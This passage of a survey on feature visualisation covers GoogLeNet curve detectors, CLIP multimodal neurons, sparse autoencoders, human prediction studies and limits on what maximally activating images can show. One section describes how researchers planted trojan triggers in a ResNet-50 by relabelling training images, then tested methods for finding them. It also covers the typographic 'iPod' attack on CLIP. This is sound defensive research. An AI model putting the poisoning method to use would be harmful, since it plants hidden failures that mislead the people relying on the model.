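where $p(a)$ is the share of cases with activation $a$. For example, an activation of 10 in 10% of cases adds 1 to the average, and so does an activation of 500 in 0.2% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and noise. That may be right, but it means that nearly half of the output came from images in which a careful observer had not seen a matching curve.

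The researchers also drew curves of known orientation and curvature, since the angles in photographs hadn't been measured. Some simple drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the most effective ones matched the generated image. Colour and lighting made little difference. Sharp corners activated the unit less than curves did, and its activation rose as the corners became rounder. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, one unit's activation fell as the activation of the next unit in the family rose.

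The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. The generated images show the preferred curve clearly but don't show how fragile the response to it is.

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. *Zoom In* reports that a curve detector in 3b receives strong positive weights from a simpler curve detector of the same orientation in the layer before, and that these weights are arranged along a curve. Units that take input from the 3b detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built replacement curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, following their account of how the originals work. The replacements approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to different colours and textures.

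A network built by hand to detect curves behaved like the original, which would not have happened if the curves had come from the regulariser. The researchers can't explain many of the smaller weights, and they haven't ruled out that some rare stimulus other than a curve also activates the units. Still, this finding has passed more kinds of tests than any other in feature visualisation.

The work took months, though the team had expected a week. The ten curve detectors are about 0.1% of GoogLeNet's unique neurons, which number around 10,000 according to Distill, the online journal that published the project. Cammarata and colleagues argue that this much effort is usually unnecessary, because they had understood the basics at first glance from a generated image and some dataset examples. That worked for curves, but the team had chosen curves partly because curves are easy to study.

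In the next layer, 4a, unit 406 looked at first glance like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, and they use it as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be.

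### One subject in many forms

A single unit in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can respond to images that look almost nothing alike. Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's units with generated images and dataset examples in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit responds to pictures and sketches of Spider-Man, to other characters from the same comics and to the written word "spider". Others respond to particular famous people, regions of the world, facial expressions or holidays. A unit for positive feelings responds to written thanks in English, French, German and Spanish.

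Ghiasi and colleagues found similar units in vision transformers trained with captions, and contrasted them with units that respond to visual appearance. This suggests that the captions, rather than the architecture, are responsible for these units. A caption can mention Spider-Man whether the picture is a photograph, a drawing or a page of text, so CLIP's training rewards similar representations of all three.

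Goh and colleagues also tested how strongly written words affect the model's output. When they stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on an apple and had CLIP classify the image using a list of class names, it chose "iPod" with near certainty. The test confirms that writing can outweigh an object's appearance. CLIP could give only one label, so it may still have represented the apple.

CLIP can recognise some things that have no unit of their own. For example, it can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no unit for the city.

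### Several facets of one unit

A single generated image can't show a comic-book hero, a sketch and a written word equally well. Ordinary class outputs have the same problem. A classifier has to recognise a grocery store from its front and from its shelves, but a search that starts from noise may produce only one of these views or mix pieces of several.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, look for the facets first and then run a separate search for each. For a class output of CaffeNet, the procedure works as follows:

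1. Run all the training photographs of the class, about 1,300, through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the last layer before the logits.
2. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, which places similar photographs close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximisation from this average.

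For "bell pepper", this gave separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", it gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The colours were more natural than in earlier images, presumably because a single image no longer had to combine red peppers with green ones.

For some of the grocery store images, the network's top classification was "custard apple" or "fig", followed by "grocery store". This makes sense because many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit. It shows that the "grocery store" output responds to things that also belong to other classes.

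One drawback of the method is that a search that starts from an average of red peppers will probably produce red peppers. The number of clusters is also fixed in advance, so the method returns ten images whether a unit has two facets or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same method to hidden units, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each one most, and reported that units in higher layers have more facets. Judged by eye, the images support this, but the method can't measure how many facets a unit has when the number of clusters is fixed.

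*Feature Visualization* avoids using photographs by optimising several images together and rewarding them for being different. To compare their styles, the software computes a Gram matrix for each image from the activations in a layer. If $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$, the matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\, a_j(x,y).$$

An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ tend to be active at the same positions. The diversity term adds up the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of images $p$ and $q$, with a minus sign:

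$$C = -\sum_{p} \sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_q)\|},$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a matrix as one long list. The search maximises this term together with the activation.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for stripes and one for red. For an image with red stripes on the left, both channels have an activation of 1 at the left position and 0 at the right, so all four entries of the Gram matrix are 1. Moving the red stripes to the right leaves the matrix unchanged, so the two images have a cosine similarity of 1. An image with stripes on the left and plain red on the right has a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its similarity to the first image is $2/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, but not moving the same combination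 to a new position.

The diversity term revealed four kinds of curved pattern for one unit in GoogLeNet's layer 4a, and several types of ball for another in layer 5a. But making the images differ can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or combine features unnaturally. The images for the ball unit, for instance, didn't separate footballs neatly from golf balls and tennis balls. Clusters of real photographs separate these better, though they can show only what is in the dataset.

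### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer 4e is harder to describe than a unit that responds to peppers of different colours, because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. With the diversity term, the search produced images of cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes the unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It argues that these have no hidden similarity, because the generated images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things.

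If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a single search that ends on a cat won't show that the unit also responds to cars. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic or as having several facets depends partly on human categories, because people have a word that covers both shop fronts and shelves of fruit but none that covers both cats and cars.

Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suggest that such units result from superposition, in which features share neurons. If so, the neuron may be the wrong thing to visualise.

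### From neurons to directions

A layer's activations at one position form a list of numbers $a$, and any list $v$ of the same length defines a direction. The response along that direction is the weighted sum $v \cdot a$. A single neuron is the case where one entry of $v$ is 1 and the rest are 0. Activation maximisation works for any differentiable objective, including the response along any direction.

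A small example shows why directions can be clearer than neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a cat produces the activations $(1,1,0)$, a car $(1,0,1)$ and a dog $(0,1,1)$. Each neuron responds to two of the three objects, so every neuron is polysemantic. But the direction $(1,1,-1)$ gives 2 for the cat and 0 for the car and the dog. Similarly, the directions $(1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$ respond only to the car and only to the dog, respectively.

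In real networks, nobody knows the useful directions in advance. In their work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that single neurons were meaningful more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They chose their published examples by hand, so we can't use the pictures to estimate how often random directions seem interpretable.

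Combining neurons can give predictable results. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined a neuron for black-and-white images with a neuron for mosaics, the search produced a black-and-white mosaic. They also generated series of images that change gradually from one neuron's pattern to another's. But a layer with hundreds of neurons has far too many combinations to try, and they wrote in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful ones.

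In *Activation Atlas*, Carter and colleagues (2019) took their directions from real photographs. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the list of activations at one random position in each. They then arranged these lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and generated an image from each average. The result is a grid of small images that change gradually from one region to the next.

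An atlas shows combinations of neurons that are commonly active together, which images of individual neurons can't show. It can also show what distinguishes similar classes. In the atlas for "wok" and "frying pan", for example, noodles appear on the wok side. But averaging blends all the activations in a cell, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can place unrelated activations side by side. An atlas also doesn't identify the separate features that make up each combination.

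### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for those separate features. It turns a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list $f$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer, and $f_i$ measures how much of direction $i$ is present. A common training objective is to minimise

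$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the others to zero.

In the three-neuron example, a picture containing a cat and a car might produce $(2,1,1)$. With the dictionary $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the SAE can rewrite this as one cat, one car and no dog. With more directions than neurons, many combinations would give the same activations, and the penalty favours those that use few directions. This works only if few features are present at once, which is an assumption about the network that the SAE does not establish.

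Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the first five layers of GoogLeNet, with two to eight times as many directions as neurons. Some neurons that had been uninterpretable on their own contributed to interpretable features. Gorton also found curve detectors at orientations that the known units covered poorly. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and attributed them partly to other units that respond to curves in two orientations. Their account of the ten units still holds, but those units don't capture everything the layer represents about curves.

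Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the longer list is itself misleading. The orientation of a curve varies continuously around a circle, but an SAE that allows only single directions has to cut this circle into slices and give each slice a separate feature, as the ten neurons do. Fel and colleagues replaced the single directions with blocks of directions that switch on and off together. For the curves in GoogLeNet, one block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation.

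They then drew curves at every angle $\theta$ and split the block's response into waves of the form $\cos \omega\theta$ and $\sin \omega\theta$. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave with $\omega = 1$ distinguishes all orientations. The one with $\omega = 2$ has the same value for a curve and its copy rotated by 180 degrees, because $\cos 2(\theta + 180^\circ) = \cos 2\theta$. This may explain why some families of curve units in GoogLeNet don't distinguish such pairs.

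The case for blocks is stronger for curves than in general. In a test on artificial data, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each hidden factor, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. But the researchers had built the data from the kinds of factor that blocks assume. DINOv3 provides better evidence, because blocks of two to four directions described its activations in fewer bits than an SAE did, though the network may not use the shorter description.

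A feature with internal structure also needs more than one generated image, since a single image can't represent something like a whole circle of orientations. For one block in DINOv3, *Structuring Sparsity* shows MACO images for points along a path through the block. The images change smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and so do real patches from the same regions of the block.

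### Explaining a feature by changing it

SAEs can produce thousands of features for one layer. Researchers can generate images for each of them, as Zhou and colleagues did with a guided diffusion model. They can also alter a feature inside the network and observe the effect.

*SALVE* combines the two. Activation maximisation for one feature of a small classifier produced round objects with the texture of golf balls. To test what such features do, Flovik, the author, edited the weights of the final layer:

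$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \max(0,\, 1 - \alpha |c_j|).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects neuron $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the feature's weight on that neuron, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing a feature associated with churches reduced accuracy for "church" to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Suppressing a feature for towers had little effect on accuracy for churches but made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped.

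These edits show that a class depends on the neurons a feature uses. They don't fully isolate the feature, because the formula weakens everything that passes through those neurons, including other features. A change in accuracy also doesn't show what the feature looks like.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, obtained descriptions of features without generating an image. They used models in which a vision network passes its activations to a language model. They fed in a plain white image, added one SAE direction to the activations at every position, and asked the language model to describe the picture. The usual alternative is to give the language model the five photographs that activate the feature most.

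To test a description, they generated images from it with a diffusion model and compared these with random photographs. The score is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so a useless description would score about 0.5. For a middle layer of the vision network in Gemma 3, descriptions from the white image scored 0.675. Descriptions from the top photographs scored 0.791 when a heat map marked the active regions, and adding the SAE direction to those photographs raised the score to 0.838.

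The white image did help the language model avoid a familiar mistake, describing an animal when the feature responds to the background. For a feature that responds to branches, the model described a bird perched on a branch when given the top photographs, but thin, intertwined branches with berries when given the white image. The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most on another score, which measures how well a description locates the active region. For 125 of them, the descriptions based on photographs with heat maps made this mistake. It is probably rarer among features in general, since the researchers chose these 300 because the methods disagreed on them.

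Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the altered activations back into a picture. If $h$ is the list of activations for one patch of a photograph, $z_k$ the activation of SAE feature $k$ there and $w_k$ its direction, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The method adds only this change to the original activations, because using the SAE's full reconstruction would bring in errors from every other feature. The network's last layer then processes the altered patches, and a separately trained decoder turns the result into an image.

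Strengthening a feature in an image can separate properties that always occur together in photographs. For one feature, the photographs with the highest activations showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have been detecting the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening it turned the tail white and left the rest of the bird largely unchanged.

To measure whether the pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, various kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They chose pairs that looked similar to the vision network overall but differed strongly in the feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for 1,000 features per dataset in DINOv3:

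| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and altered pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

On birds and cars, the altered pictures raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. Photographs with low activations raised it by about six, and they need no decoder. On ImageNet, the altered pictures slightly reduced accuracy. They therefore seem most useful for distinguishing fine details, and even then as a supplement to real photographs.

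Interventions also differ from activation maximisation because they start from a change in activation and show how the decoder draws it. The decoder learned from real images, so it can add details of its own, as generators used for activation maximisation can. Gu and colleagues checked whether the altered feature's activation had moved in the intended direction. It had in only 64.4% of cases for features of single patches, and in 87.0% for features that summarise the whole image, which they altered through combinations of patch features.

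## Whether the images help people predict and debug a network

A generated image gives a viewer an idea of what a unit detects. For the curve detectors, months of checking supported that idea, but few units get that much attention. A quicker test is to ask the viewer which of two new photographs will activate the unit more, then run both through the network. Someone who understands the unit should be able to predict the result.

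### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside a network. They tested channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw some reference images for a channel and then two photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that activates the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

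Some participants saw reference images generated with the method in *Feature Visualization*. Others saw dataset examples, which the researchers included as a simple baseline. In the fullest version of the task, participants saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Participants | Correct with generated images | Correct with dataset examples |
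|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strongest only | 23 | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without reference images, participants did little better than guessing, so the generated images helped, but the photographs helped more. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs.

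The experiments also addressed the suspicions that feature visualisations make sense only to specialists and that published images are unusually clear. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels chosen for their interpretable images than for random ones, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a modest difference in either case.

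One objection is that the task favours dataset examples, because the two photographs participants chose between came from the same extremes of the same collection as those examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualisation see it as an advantage that generated images need not look natural.

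This is a fair defence of the task as a test of prediction, but the task is a weaker test of understanding. If all the top photographs for a bird detector show a bird on a branch, a participant who believes the unit detects branches will still choose the right photograph. A generated image that shows whether the unit detects the bird or the branch gives no advantage in this task.

### Predicting the effect of covering something up

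Similar points from reviewers and audiences led to a second experiment. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector should now tend to choose wrongly.

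Fifty online participants took part in each of the five conditions, which differed in their reference images. Accuracy was 60 ± 3% without reference images and 68 ± 4% with generated ones. It was 66% to 67% with dataset examples, a mixture of dataset examples and generated images, or photographs blurred except at the most important patch. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of reference image.

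Participants could beat 50% without reference images by following simple rules. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave the right answer about 63% of the time, as did always choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area.

Generated images thus did as well as photographs here, but they did not show the advantage in identifying causes that had motivated the method. The task may have been too hard to reveal whether some kinds of image are more informative than others. Two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. The blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the important patch, helped no more than ordinary ones. A square of fixed size also can't always cover exactly the part that matters. The safer conclusion is that none of the images helped people much in predicting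 the effect of a change.

Accuracy varied more between channels than between kinds of reference image. Participants did well on a channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for most channels their accuracy was close to 50% or a little above it.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

A larger network has room to give each feature its own unit, which might make the units easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, but two had first learned from 400 million images with captions. The researchers tested 767 units and collected answers from about 30 people for each.

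Units were no easier to predict in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. With dataset examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Generated images helped less than dataset examples for all nine networks. People did significantly better with images generated from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from the ordinary version, which fits the earlier finding that robust networks give more readable images. But even for the robust network, dataset examples helped far more.

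When people used generated images, their accuracy tended to be lower for networks that classified photographs better. This may be due more to the method than to the networks, because researchers had developed its settings mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they could not revisit every setting, and there was no generally accepted method for vision transformers. Dataset examples need no such tuning, so they allow a fairer comparison of the networks.

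For an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions, the researchers also replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These still activate the unit strongly, though in a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate it more. Accuracy fell close to 50% with generated images. It also fell sharply with dataset examples, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

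The generated images became nearly useless when the task used less extreme photographs, which suggests that the extreme photographs in the original task had not made them less useful. An image generated to produce the strongest response may not show what causes moderate responses, a limit that also follows from theory. Dataset examples that produce the strongest responses have the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

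### An automatic judge

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, and most networks have many more units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Let $E^+$ be the reference images that activate a unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two photographs to choose from, where $q^+$ is the right answer, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between photograph $q$ and the images in $E$. The probability of a correct choice is

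$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the constant $\alpha$ to people's answers for 5% of the units they had tested before. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

For example, suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is then $0.6 - 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.5$. If $\alpha$ were 5, the probability of choosing correctly would be $\sigma(2.5)$, or about 92%.

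The automatic scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.80 across the units that people had already judged, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the scores to predict the results of a new experiment. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units from each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

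They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, so conclusions about feature visualisation drawn mainly from that network may not apply as well to others. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from a minority of units that were very hard to predict. In a small exploratory comparison, features from two kinds of SAE scored no better overall than the layer's original units.

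These scores use dataset examples as references, so they don't measure how helpful generated images are. They also depend only on how similar images look. A unit scores high if its top photographs resemble one another and differ from those at the bottom of its range, even if no one can name the property they share.

### Ruling out the wrong answer

The formula also shows that a person can choose correctly without knowing what activates the unit. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.3 to both sets of references, so nothing links it to the strong ones. If $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.2 to the strong references and 0.6 to the weak ones, the bracket is 0.4. With $\alpha = 5$, the probability of a correct choice is still 88%, because the person can rule out $q^-$ by its similarity to the weak references.

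Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people do this. They kept the weak reference images but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give little information about what it detects. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

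The difference between these baselines can change the ranking of networks. In the 2023 comparison, people shown dataset examples scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50's score is 23 percentage points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32's is 27 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher by that measure. The averages for the 835 networks could be similarly distorted, since the automatic score also gives credit for ruling out the wrong photograph.

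In the first experiment, photographs beat generated images by 8 points even when participants saw only one strongly activating image and had no weakly activating images to help them rule out the wrong answer. Ruling out the wrong answer therefore cannot fully explain the photographs' lead, though the weak photographs may account for some of its increase to 19 points when participants saw nine strong and nine weak images.

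### Have newer methods closed the gap?

The generated images in these prediction experiments came from the 2017 method, sometimes with adjusted settings. MACO (2023), VITAL (2025) and EnergyDPS (2026) each did better than older methods in user studies, but those studies compared generated images with one another and did not test whether people predict activations better with the new images than with dataset examples.

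Colin and colleagues also ran their own study with MACO images, covering six vision transformers and about 6,000 SAE features. Their analysis included 377 participants. For each feature, people saw a MACO image, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. Neither task was multiple choice, so people could not answer by ruling out wrong options.

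The clicks earned up to 100 points, with 50 for a place where the feature's activation was average for that photograph. The median score was between 71 and 86, depending on the network, so people could often locate the features. A network trained on ImageNet labels scored highest, above four newer general-purpose networks. Everyone saw the MACO image together with photographs and heat maps, so how much it contributed is unknown.

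The study gives a reason to be careful with ratings of clarity, since viewers may feel sure of what a picture means and still be misled. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other network.

In the closest recent test of prediction, by Gu and colleagues, altered pictures were less useful to an AI judge than photographs with low activations. Although the judge was not a person and the pictures came from changing a feature rather than maximising it, the result gives no sign that newer images have become better than photographs. These studies have not tested whether newer images now match photographs in the original task with human participants.

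### Searching for planted flaws

Dataset examples can show only what is in the dataset, a limitation that none of these tasks measures. If a network makes a mistake whenever a particular sticker appears, and no available photograph contains the sticker, looking through photographs will not uncover the problem, but a search that generates its own images might.

To test this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong class. The researchers created them by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images and training the network further. They used three kinds of trigger, with four of each kind.

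| Kind of trigger | Example | Wrong class | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in it | Fork | Cicada | 31–43% |

The researchers then used nine methods to generate or select images that might reveal each trigger. They showed ten images per trigger to online participants, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another group of 100 saw the images from all nine methods. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

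Feature visualisation with the Fourier parameterisation showed no convincing success. It made little difference whether the search maximised the output for the wrong class or the inner neurons that contributed most to that output. But maximising the same class output was among the better methods when a small network computed the image instead, much as in the indirect encoding that Nguyen and colleagues had used for fooling images. The network under study and the objective were the same, so the choice of parameterisation strongly affected whether the trigger became visible. The failure of the Fourier images therefore does not mean that activation maximisation can't find these flaws.

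The other three successful methods looked for a patch that makes the network mistake some other photograph for a bullfrog. Two made such patches with an image generator, and the third searched for natural images that had the same effect. This fits the purpose better than an ordinary search for the image that most strongly activates "bullfrog". Pictures of bullfrogs also raise that output, so the ordinary search can succeed by producing frogs without ever showing an emoji.

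Even so, participants identified the trigger less than half the time with any single method. They did best when they saw images from all nine methods, although the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers. The researchers also tried CLIP as an automatic judge, but it was less accurate and less consistent than people.

Attribution methods, an alternative to generating images, did not do well either. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on photographs that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether their maps highlighted it. Most had trouble beating a simple edge detector. Generated images therefore achieved more with less information, since the search that produced them had no access to examples of the trigger.

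A public competition followed, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). One challenge was to beat the previous best method, which had helped people identify 49% of the triggers. The team that set the new record trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer but don't look like the wrong class.

The other challenge was to discover four more triggers, all natural objects, that the organisers had kept secret. Prototype Generation was the closest of the five entries to ordinary feature visualisation. It optimises pixels with weak regularisers and rewards several images for differing from one another. Its creators correctly guessed a spoon, a carrot and a chair, but mistook a potted plant for a Christmas tree. They reported that they had changed the objective because maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers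 behind stronger, legitimate features of the class.

Two entries, the record-setting patch generator and TextCAVs, found all four triggers. TextCAVs generates no images. It uses CLIP to translate a long list of words into directions in the network, then measures how sensitive a class output is to each word. To pick out the triggers, it selects words that affect the flawed network but not a clean one. The patch generator also used a clean network for comparison.

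The competition shows that generated images can help people find a flaw they have no examples of. But real flaws are likely to be harder to find. Planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong link to the wrong class, the teams knew which classes were affected, and participants in the surveys had only eight options. A developer who suspects a problem in a newly trained network may have to search 1,000 classes without a clean copy of the network or a list of options.

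## What the input of highest activation can guarantee about a unit

In the prediction experiments, people did much better on some units than on others, and nobody could tell beforehand which units the images would help with. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) approached the problem mathematically. They defined understanding a unit as being able to predict its response to new inputs, and asked what a person must already know about the unit to make reliable predictions from the inputs that activate it most and least.

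### Two units with the same extremes

Take two units that receive an image of two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1:

$$a_L(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad a_R(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

The units $a_L$ and $a_R$ both have their lowest activation, 0, at $(0,0)$ and their highest, 1, at $(1,1)$, so a perfect search returns the same black image and the same white image for both. But the input $(1,0)$ gives 0.9 for $a_L$ and 0.1 for $a_R$. Someone who has only the two images and their activations has to predict the same value for both units at this input. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for each unit, and any other prediction is further off for one of them.

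Geirhos and colleagues generalise this. They scale activations to lie between 0 and 1 and describe the visualisation of a unit $f$ by four items:

$$V(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}).$$

This section assumes that we know a unit's inputs of lowest and highest activation and the two activations themselves, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The assumption is generous, because a real search only approximates them. A decoder $D$ is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation on every input. One decoder ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint of $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so it is never wrong by more than half the range.

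Their main theorem says that for many kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ of such a kind and every decoder, there is a unit $f'$ of the same kind with exactly the same visualisation, for which

$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(V(f'))(x) \big| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof constructs pairs of units that have the same extremes but differ as much as possible between them. For example, let $x$ be the average brightness of an image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which stays at 0 up to medium grey and then rises to 1. The second computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$, which rises to 1 at medium grey and stays there. Both units give 0 for black and 1 for white, but for medium grey the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. (A slight slope on the flat stretches would make black the only minimum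 and white the only maximum.) Many photographs have roughly medium brightness, so units with the same extremes can differ on ordinary inputs.

The visualisations of the brightness pair also don't let a user predict whether a unit's activation is closer to its highest or lowest value, which is easier than predicting the activation itself. For a grey image, the activation is closer to the lowest value for one unit and to the highest for the other, but the two units have identical visualisations.

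### Which assumptions restore a guarantee

A user who knows something about the unit can rule out some functions, and the remaining ones might be easier to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of such assumptions, with these results:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest value? |
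|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network with the lowest possible average error on its training data | No | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
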